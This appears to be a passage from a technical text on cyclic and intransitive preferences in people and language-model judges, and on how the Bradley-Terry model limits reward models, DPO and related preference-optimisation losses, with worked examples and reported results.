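Tversky's experiment with five gambles is the best-known evidence that one person's preferences can form a stable cycle. For every pair in the cycle, the student with the clearest pattern made the cyclic choice in at least 15 of 20 trials. A fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 20 only 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely because this student was the most extreme of several.

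In 2010 and 2011 the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that cyclic choices don't always show cyclic preferences. A person might have a consistent ranking at every moment but switch rankings between trials, and their choices could then form a cycle, as a group's votes can. Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and many later studies, and concluded that much of the supposed evidence for cyclic preferences was compatible with such switching.

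The two accounts are hard to separate, as the same student's choices illustrate. Any single ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices around the loop, so if the student only switched between rankings, the five choice probabilities could total at most 4. The estimated total is 4.10, but with 20 trials per pair its standard error is 0.19, so the excess could be due to chance.

The dispute weakens the case that individual people often hold cyclic preferences, which matters more for psychology than for the Bradley-Terry model. The model's scores cannot reproduce cyclic choice probabilities, whether the person held a cyclic preference or switched between consistent rankings.

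### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Researchers can ask a language model to judge every pair as often as they like, so cycles are easier to measure in automated judges than in people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare all three pairs. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts were inconsistent.

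| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two similar, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce, and they barely depend on how different the models being compared are. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, though less so when the answers were similar in quality. Some of its cycles occurred on instructions where the order of the answers made no difference, so position bias can't fully explain them.

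Both judges are now old models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o on responses from the preference dataset Nectar. It also reports less intransitivity for GPT-4o than for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but also more intransitive. Xu and colleagues likewise found that such reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. This may be because a judge that writes out its reasons emphasises different attributes in different comparisons, like the labeller who looks at only one attribute at a time.

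Cycle rates of 2% to 8% are close to what noise could produce. Casu and colleagues asked six recent judges the same questions twice, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 80.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 96.9% (DiffusionGemma). By the half-rate rule, judges this noisy would produce cycles in about 1.5% to 10% of triples even with a fixed ranking. The comparison is rough because Casu and colleagues sampled verdicts with some randomness, while Xu and colleagues used the least random setting and averaged repeated calls. Still, a low cycle rate in single verdicts is weak evidence that a judge's underlying preferences are cyclic.

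Some researchers treat cycles as errors to remove. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt several times, collect a full set of verdicts for each version, and discard the sets with too many contradictions before ranking the models. A Bradley-Terry model will tend to fit the remaining verdicts better, but this improvement comes from the filter and isn't evidence for the model. Huang, Sun and Yang also count it as a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A does not tie with C. Scores can explain this pattern, because in the Rao-Kupper model two differences that are each too small for the judge to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

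### Ordered preferences that do not fit

Counting cycles does not detect preferences that have a clear ranking but whose strengths do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested for both cycles and poorly fitting strengths. They asked seven open-weight language models to compare all 1,225 pairs among 50 items in each of four tasks. They sampled repeatedly, used four wordings of each question and presented each pair in both orders. Two tasks have right answers and ask which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

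Chawla and colleagues' main measure is how far each triple, ranked by average win rate, falls short of strong stochastic transitivity. This *deficit* is 0.1 for the labeller who chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.9 but A over C with only 0.8, and zero for any triple that obeys the rule. They averaged the deficit over all triples.

Random sampling makes this average positive even when the rule holds exactly, so they subtracted a noise baseline. They fitted the best increasing curve from the gap in average win rate to the preference probability, simulated 1,000 datasets from it, and used the average deficit in the simulations as the baseline. The remainder is the excess deficit. Because the baseline allows any increasing curve, the excess doesn't include departures that a different curve, such as Thurstone's, would explain. They also repeated the calculation separately for each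 wording and order, so that combining different questions could not create the effect. The table gives the excess deficit in percentage points across the models.

| Task | Smallest | Median model | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.02 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Jokes | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Isotope half-lives | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Moral dilemmas | 2.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |

All the excesses were statistically significant. The half-life figures cover six of the models. A second measure, based on the product rule, gave excesses of similar size.

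Some violations are cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the average deficit combines cycles with ordered triples whose outer preference is too weak, so it doesn't show how common either is. The baseline is also approximate because it uses the average win rate in place of the score. Chawla and colleagues justify this for scores that are close together, but a model that has learned most city populations has scores that are far apart.

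Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues suggested for people. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out comparisons better than one set of scores. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the fitted mixture places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third among the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main ranking. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. The misfit here comes from unstable factual knowledge, not conflicting values.

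They also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the moral dilemmas and found three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the largest weight favors saving children and pregnant women, while the second favors saving law-abiding, high-status people, such as doctors and executives, over them. However, a choice between two lives may divide people more sharply than a choice between two chatbot answers.

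### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards average results over many prompts, which hides most of the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models against one another and found no cycles in the averaged win rates, although there were cycles on individual instructions. A few cycles appeared in the averages when they showed the judge each pair of answers in random order instead of averaging its verdicts over both orders.

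The averaged win rates still don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under the model, GPT-4-Turbo should then beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of their comparisons. These preferences are ordered and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but their cycle sum is −0.19, whereas the model requires 0.

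Small inconsistencies like this can affect rankings when language models are close in quality. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, ranking language models by their win rate against a single opponent would give the same order whichever opponent was used. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout, though some of the changes may be due to noise. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the pairings gave a ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.863, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval's ranking against a single opponent (both corrected for length). The fitted scores can therefore be useful even though the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right.

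Chatbot Arena's own scores also come from a Bradley-Terry model. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the scores assume that preferences are transitive and that the sampling of comparisons is unbiased. The developers of a competing platform checked the first assumption in *Inclusion Arena* (2025). They gave each model two numbers, u and v, in a formula that allows cycles:

log-odds(A over B) = u_A v_B − u_B v_A

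If every v is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with u as the score. The fitted values of v were close to 1 on their own platform and more spread out on Chatbot Arena, and they take the wider spread as a sign of possible cycles. But an extra parameter also fits noise, and the spread doesn't measure the number or strength of any cycles.

Frauen and colleagues compared ranking methods on Chatbot Arena data covering 20 models and 32,980 prompts. Rankings by average win rate and by rank centrality were both closer to an earlier published ranking than the Bradley-Terry ranking was. This does not test how well Bradley-Terry fits the data either, because the earlier ranking is not known to be correct. Frauen and colleagues also averaged scores over prompts, which can rank models differently from average win rates, just as averaging over people can. They measured the effect of misspecification only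 on synthetic data.

### What a finer representation reveals

A reward model can also fit badly because its network doesn't distinguish between responses that people see as different. The network computes each score from its internal *representation* of the response, so responses with the same representation must get the same score. Dong and colleagues separate this problem from inconsistency in the preferences.

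Write p for the true pooled probability of a preference and q for the model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs of responses that have the same two representations. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q)

The first term, the *embedding loss*, measures the information about preferences that the representation discards. The second, the *agreement cost*, measures how far the scores are from the preferences that remain visible. The proof splits log(p/q) into log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q), and does the same for the reverse choice. The second logarithm is the same for all pairs that the network represents identically, so averaging over those pairs replaces p with p̃.

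Their example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose the representation can't distinguish A from C. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so on average it appears evenly matched with the pair. Every visible preference is then one half, and equal scores reproduce that. The agreement cost is zero, and the embedding loss makes up the entire excess loss of 0.057 per compared pair. If a finer representation distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the cycle becomes visible and the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

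For any representation, Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≥ 2 × average of (p − p̃)² + (ℓ²/2) × P

Here P is the weighted probability that three random responses form a majority cycle in which every preference is at least ½ + δ, and ℓ is the log-odds of ½ + δ. Cycles that include a near-certain preference get less weight. The bound assumes that the model's predictions are no closer to 0 or 1 than p̃. With the finer representation in the example, the bound is 0.012 for three responses drawn with replacement, while the true excess loss is 0.038. Because P includes only majority cycles, it is zero for ordered preferences. A preliminary result replaces P with the squared cycle sum, so it also covers ordered preferences that no scores fit.

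As a representation becomes finer, the first term of the bound can only fall, while the agreement cost can rise. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate level of detail may be best. But a finer representation can't increase the lowest achievable excess loss, because it still allows every set of scores that the coarser one did. In the example, the total stays at 0.057. Any increase in the total must therefore come from something else, such as incomplete training or too few labels to fit the extra detail.

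The theory was tested on three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale. These were turned into choices by assuming that each person prefers the joke with the higher rating. The sushi dataset contains people's rankings of types of sushi, which were used to calculate how often one type ranks above another. MT-Bench contains human preferences between models' answers in multi-turn conversations. A pretrained sentence encoder represented the jokes, sushi types and answers. Items with the same representation at a given level of detail shared one score.

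On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The paper presents these results as curves, without numerical estimates of the excess loss. If the representations are nested and the scores minimise the loss exactly, the total can't rise as detail is added, so the increases probably reflect how the scores were fitted.

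Jester and the sushi data are also imperfect stand-ins for preference labels. A person who rates or ranks every item can't contradict themselves, so these datasets can show disagreement between people but not cycles within one person. Everyone also judges the same small set of items, with no prompts. The MT-Bench data are closer to fine-tuning data, but sampling noise can raise the agreement cost there. With a finer representation, there are fewer labels to average for each pair of representations, and noisy estimates have non-zero cycle sums even when the true preferences fit the model. A noise baseline like the one Chawla and colleagues used would help to separate sampling noise from real departures from the model.

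Dong and colleagues also studied repeated training, in which each round shifts the responses towards high-scoring ones and then refits the model. This process can converge only when all remaining responses have the same score. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss increased.

### The size of the departures

Excess loss can be used to compare some of these results. For the student with the clearest cycle in Tversky's experiment, the best scores have an excess loss of 0.22 per pair over the five pairs in the cycle, about four times that of the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. For the three models with win rates of 50%, 68% and 72%, the excess loss is about 0.0005. Tversky selected the student for signs of cyclic choice, and the win rates are averages over a whole benchmark, so neither figure represents a typical set of responses to one prompt.

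There is least evidence about how people choose among several responses to the same prompt, which is the case that matters most in fine-tuning. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measure how noisy these choices are, but not whether they form cycles or have non-zero cycle sums. Measuring that directly would require many labels. Six responses make 15 pairs, so 100 labels per pair would mean 1,500 labels for a single prompt.

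## How the limit enters direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still gives each response one score, the implicit reward, so it can represent exactly the same preferences as a Bradley-Terry reward model. When no scores fit the preferences exactly, DPO training targets the same policy that RLHF would derive from the closest-fitting scores. The policy network can add a second limit, because it may be unable to express the right scores even when they exist.

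### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the best policy maximises the average of

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

over its own responses. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β = log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The right-hand side would average to a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total corrects this. Let

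Z = the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π\*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the score:

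r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another:

r_A − r_B = β log( π\*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β log( π\*(B) / π_ref(B) )

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on such differences. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one labelled pair:

−log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

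In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, Z is 3.70 and the best policy's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The implicit rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is lower than the original score by log Z, or 1.31, so the differences between them are still 1, 1 and 2.

Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to β times the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred, so pairs that these rewards rank in the wrong order count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

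### The same preferences as a reward model

In DPO, any policy implies a single numerical reward for each response, so the log-odds it predicts sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. DPO can therefore represent only the preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can.

DPO can also represent all the preferences that a reward model can. For any scores r, the formula above gives a policy π\* whose implicit reward is r(y) − β log Z, which differs from r only by a constant for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove that every set of scores is some policy's implicit reward, up to such constants. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. They say that DPO loses no generality. This is true compared with other Bradley-Terry methods, but all of these methods, including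 DPO, leave out preferences with a non-zero cycle sum.

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the loss still measures a weighted KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. This holds whether a reward model or a policy supplies the scores. Both can produce the same predictions, so both reach the same minimum, and putting the reward model's fitted scores into the formula for π\* gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence in *Generalized Preference Optimization* for any loss that depends on the difference between two scores, without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

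The value of β does not change the smallest excess loss DPO can reach when fitting the preferences. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference policy to produce the same implicit rewards.

Raheja and Pochhi describe two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response. The second relies on the reward model to score responses unlike those it was trained on. In their account, DPO removes the second but keeps the first.

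DPO and RLHF can produce different results in practice even though they have the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier providing the true reward. At every distance from the reference policy, DPO achieved higher reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. These gaps reflect how closely each method approached the shared optimum.

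### The majority favourite in a trained policy

In the earlier example where the majority favourite comes second, the fitted scores are 1.13 for A, 1.35 for B and 0 for C if labellers compare all pairs equally often. The table shows the policies these scores produce when the reference policy is uniform. The last column uses the average value people in the example place on each response, which is 6 for A, 2.9 for B and 2 for C.

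| Policy | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.63 |
| β = 10 | 34.3% | 35.1% | 30.6% | 3.69 |
| β = 1 | 38.9% | 48.6% | 12.6% | 3.99 |
| β = 0.1 | 9.7% | 90.3% | below 0.1% | 3.20 |

With β = 0.1, the policy writes B 90% of the time, although a majority prefers A to each of the other responses. If another policy always wrote A, people would choose its response over this policy's in 59% of comparisons.

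Weakening the penalty raises the average value at first, because the policy writes C less often. As the penalty weakens further, the policy starts to write B instead of A, and at β = 0.1 people are worse off on average than with the untrained reference policy.

### What a correct comparison secures

Even when DPO predicts a preference correctly, the policy may not write the preferred response more often than the other. Wills and colleagues define *contextual preference accuracy* as the share of labels that the signs of the implicit reward differences predict correctly, with half credit for ties. For two responses A and B, the implicit reward of A is higher exactly when

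π(A) / π(B) > π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

A correct prediction therefore means that training has made the preferred response more likely *relative to the other one* than it was under the reference policy. In the example with the majority favourite, contextual preference accuracy is below its maximum because training raises B relative to A.

The preferred response can still be the less likely of the two. Suppose the reference policy writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and labellers choose A with probability 0.8. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing A by 4, from 1/9 to 4/9, so A's probability rises from 10% to 31%. Contextual preference accuracy is then as high as it can be, but the policy still writes B more than twice as often as A.

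A preferred response can also lose probability. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, labellers prefer B to C, yet training lowers B's probability from 0.333 to 0.245 because A gains so much. That decline is part of the objective's intended result. A less desirable one can occur because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. Training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response much less likely and the chosen one slightly less likely, with the remaining probability going to text that no labeller has seen. Lambert shows this in the training of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened while the log-probability of the chosen ones drifted down.

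*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets.

They also worked out the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and labellers choose A over B with probability p, the best policy under either RLHF or DPO satisfies

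π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

The calculation needs an estimate of p, which came from a validation set that records how the raters split on each pair. Four models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%. Perfect training would have given 93% to 99%, taking the median over a range of values of β. With each log-probability divided by the length of the response, the models reached 53% to 54%, and the ideal was 73% to 98%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from training that stopped far from the optimum. The Bradley-Terry assumption can't explain that part, because the calculation of the ideal also makes that assumption.

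DPO rarely reversed the reference policy's ranking of a pair, partly because a reversal can require a large drop in the loss. If the log-probability of the rejected response starts c higher than that of the chosen one, the ranking reverses only when the loss on the pair falls below log(1 + exp(−βc)). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127. A gap of 20 can easily arise because the log-probability of a text is a sum over all its words or word fragments. Under contextual preference accuracy, a pair counts as correct as soon as its loss falls below 0.693, even if the ranking has not reversed.

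Low ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model writes poor responses, because labellers tend to choose longer responses, and longer texts have lower total probability. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training it rose along with the share of comparisons a model won, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference policy.

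### Whether the reference policy breaks the equivalence with RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share an objective only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair. This requires

log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) > −( r_chosen − r_rejected ) / β

In the example where the reference policy produces A 10% of the time, the left side of the condition is −2.20 and the right side is −1.39, so the condition fails. Yang and colleagues say that DPO and RLHF then have different optimal policies. The formula from Chen and colleagues contradicts this, because it gives both methods the same optimal policy for any reference policy.

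The disagreement comes from a step in the proof by Yang and colleagues. They shift the best RLHF policy towards the preferred response and conclude that the DPO loss falls, but they count only the labels in which that response wins. Suppose the shift raises the odds of writing A from 4/9 to 1. The loss falls from 0.223 to 0.105 when A wins, but rises from 1.609 to 2.303 when B wins, which happens in 20% of labels. The average loss rises from 0.500 to 0.545, so the RLHF policy was already the best one for DPO. The same step would also apply when the condition holds, so it can't show that the condition matters.

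If a dataset has only one label for each pair, one response in each pair wins every time, so neither DPO nor an unrestricted reward model has a finite optimum, whatever the reference policy is.

The condition correctly identifies when the optimum of both methods leaves the rejected response at least as likely as the chosen one. Some developers may regard this as a failure, although the KL penalty is designed to produce this compromise. Yang and colleagues propose an objective that adds a reward for making chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. Their loss subtracts a margin from the difference in implicit reward, and the margin is larger when the reference policy gives the two responses low probability.

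Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, against 25.1% when trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult technical prompts, it won 32.6% against 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either side. The margin changes how far training moves the policy, but each response still has only one implicit reward.

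### When the policy cannot express the scores

DPO and RLHF can have different optima when the policy can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies this case, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards can't take every combination of values. If no available combination matches the true scores, DPO returns the nearest one, in the same weighted sense as before.

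Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and writes the responses with probabilities proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ), 1

The reference policy has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time and its average reward is 2. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ for D, −βθ for E and 0 for F. F's implicit reward is always halfway between those of D and E, although its true reward is the lowest of the three.

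Labellers choose D over F with probability 0.731, and matching this requires βθ = 1. But that puts D's implicit reward 2 above E's, when it should be 1 below. If labellers compare D with F much more often than they compare the other pairs, minimising the DPO loss produces this error. The table gives the exact minimisers for β = 1, together with the best policy in the same family when RLHF uses the true rewards.

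| Training | D | E | F | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| DPO, D with F 10 times as often | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.316 | 1.90 |
| DPO, D with F 100 times as often | 0.640 | 0.103 | 0.257 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

If labellers compare D with F more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO makes the best response less likely and the policy worse than the reference. This happens even with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so the cause is not a lack of data or poor training.

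This mistake can't happen in RLHF with accurate rewards. The reference policy has no penalty, so the best policy's average reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's average reward. The penalty is never negative, so the best policy's average reward can't be below the reference policy's. RLHF avoids the mistake because it first learns the rewards with a separate model, which could give D, E and F any three scores, and then optimises the policy within the restricted family. DPO uses the single parameter θ to represent both the rewards and the policy.

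This limit is separate from the one that cycle sums measure, because a larger network can reduce it.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method called AuxDPO to overcome the limit on the policy. When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference policy, and rewards affect the RLHF solution only through the average of

r(y) × (gradient of log π_ref(y) with respect to the parameters)

over the reference policy's responses. Adding numbers δ(y) to the rewards leaves the RLHF solution unchanged if the same average, with δ in place of r, is zero. AuxDPO therefore gives each training response an adjustable number δ(y) and adds it to the implicit reward in the DPO loss. The δ values absorb the part of the true rewards that the policy can't express, so the policy's parameters no longer need to compensate for it.

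In the three-response example, the gradients at θ = 0 are 1 for D, −1 for E and 0 for F, so their average weighted by δ is zero when D and E have equal δ. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Their sums reproduce all three preferences exactly, so the solution no longer depends on how often labellers compare each pair. With β = 1, the policy writes E 51% of the time and earns an average reward of 2.20. This is higher than DPO's reward but lower than RLHF's 2.42, because the theory behind AuxDPO is accurate only for large β.

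In their main experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In a second version, they trained on 80% of the benchmark's questions and tested on the rest. DPOP is a variant of DPO designed to fix some of DPO's failures.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
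|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO raised accuracy in both. It was also better than DPO at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones in all twelve comparisons across three models, although IPO beat it in one.

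These large gains don't establish that a restricted policy was the problem. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues note that a language model typically has far more parameters than there are training responses. If the gradients for those responses are linearly independent, the policy can match any scores on them, at least for small changes. The sample average is then exactly zero only if every δ is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. But AuxDPO only penalises departures from this condition, so δ can still be nonzero. Part of the benefit may therefore come from letting the model leave some labels unfitted. The tables also don't include two-stage RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is designed to recover.

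AuxDPO does not help with preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. The implicit reward plus δ(y) is still one number for each response, so the predicted log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

### Related losses on the same kind of score

Many methods change DPO's loss or its definition of the score. Tang and colleagues express several of them in a common form by treating preference learning as classification. The difference between two scores predicts which response wins, and the developer chooses a loss function that penalises wrong or weak predictions. The logistic loss gives DPO, and the squared error gives IPO. The hinge loss, which is zero once the winner leads by a set margin, gives a method called SLiC.

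*Cal-DPO* (2024) counts it as a potential advantage of IPO and SLiC that they do not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. But SLiC, like IPO, still reduces preferences to one score per response. For the example with the majority favourite, with all pairs equally common, the three losses return the following scores:

| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1.13 | 1.35 | 0 |
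| Squared error (IPO), with a target gap of 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Hinge (SLiC), with a margin of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The hinge loss ties A and B, while the other two losses put B first. The choice of loss therefore changes the compromise that training reaches, but none of the three scores A above B. Tang and colleagues found in experiments that, once they had tuned β for each loss, the losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy.

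*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) collects the formulas for many of these methods. In the table below, g is the winner's score minus the loser's, and "plus imitation" means the loss also rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. Every method listed assigns one score to each response, so they all share the restriction.

| Method | Score of response y | Loss |
|---|---|---|
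| DPO | β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | −log σ(g) |
| R-DPO | DPO's score + α × length | −log σ(g) |
| AuxDPO | DPO's score + δ(y) | −log σ(g), plus a penalty on δ |
| IPO | log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) | (g − 1/(2β))² |
| SLiC-HF | log π(y) | max(0, margin − g), plus imitation |
| RRHF | log π(y) / length | max(0, −g), plus imitation |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | β log π(y) | −log σ(g), plus imitation |
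| ORPO | log-odds of the length-averaged probability | −λ log σ(g), plus imitation |
| SimPO | β log π(y) / length | −log σ(g − γ) |
| KTO | DPO's score | compares each score with a shared baseline |

KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It pushes the scores of good responses above a baseline and the scores of bad responses below it. Any preference between two responses inferred from a KTO-trained policy comes from these separate scores.

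SimPO removes the reference policy and scores each response by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Its margin γ plays the same role as the threshold in the Rao-Kupper model of ties. In tests by Meng and colleagues on a Mistral 7B model, SimPO scored 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 15.1% for DPO and 11.8% for IPO. None of these methods can represent a preference cycle, so their differences must come from other features, such as how they treat length and how far they push the scores apart.

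## Methods that do not reduce preferences to one score

A method can drop the single score from its preference model, its training goal, or both. Dropping it from only one often achieves little. A richer preference model can represent a cycle, but if training compares every response with a fixed opponent, as IPO does, each response again gets a single score, its average result against that opponent. If the goal is instead to win comparisons but the preference model is Bradley-Terry, the best unrestricted policy still produces the highest-scoring response.

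### Models that read both responses together

The most direct approach puts the prompt and both responses into one text and trains a network to predict which response labellers choose. Munos and colleagues, for example, describe the network as an expert rater in the text and ask it whether summary 1 or summary 2 is better. The loss is still the negative log-probability of the label, but the network can now predict any probability for any pair. With unlimited data and a large enough network, the excess loss falls to zero and the predictions equal the true preference probabilities, however often each pair comes up. Munos and colleagues prove that fitted scores, by contrast, depend on how often each pair comes up whenever they get some preference probability wrong.

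Comparing responses in pairs takes a lot of computation. A reward model ranks 16 responses by scoring each of them once, while a pairwise model has to evaluate 120 pairs. In general, K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

The order of the responses also affects a pairwise model's predictions, because a language model processes text from left to right. The model might give A a 70% chance of beating B when A comes first, and B a 40% chance of beating A when B comes first, although the two should add up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order in the training data reduces this problem but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric. Averaging over both orders removes the asymmetry, giving A a 65% chance in this example, but doubles the number of readings to 240 for 16 responses.

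### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) avoids both problems by reading each response separately, as a reward model does, but returning several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, and

log-odds(A over B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Mathematicians call a function with this property *skew-symmetric*.

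If each response is an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y), the formula equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B, measured anticlockwise. A therefore beats B when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Unlike positions on a line, directions can lead back to where they started. Take three arrows of length 1, a third of a turn apart:

- A = (1, 0)
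- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The log-odds are then

- A over B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B over C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C over A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Each response beats the next with probability 0.704, as in rock-paper-scissors. Shortening the arrows to 0.895 gives probabilities of exactly 2/3.

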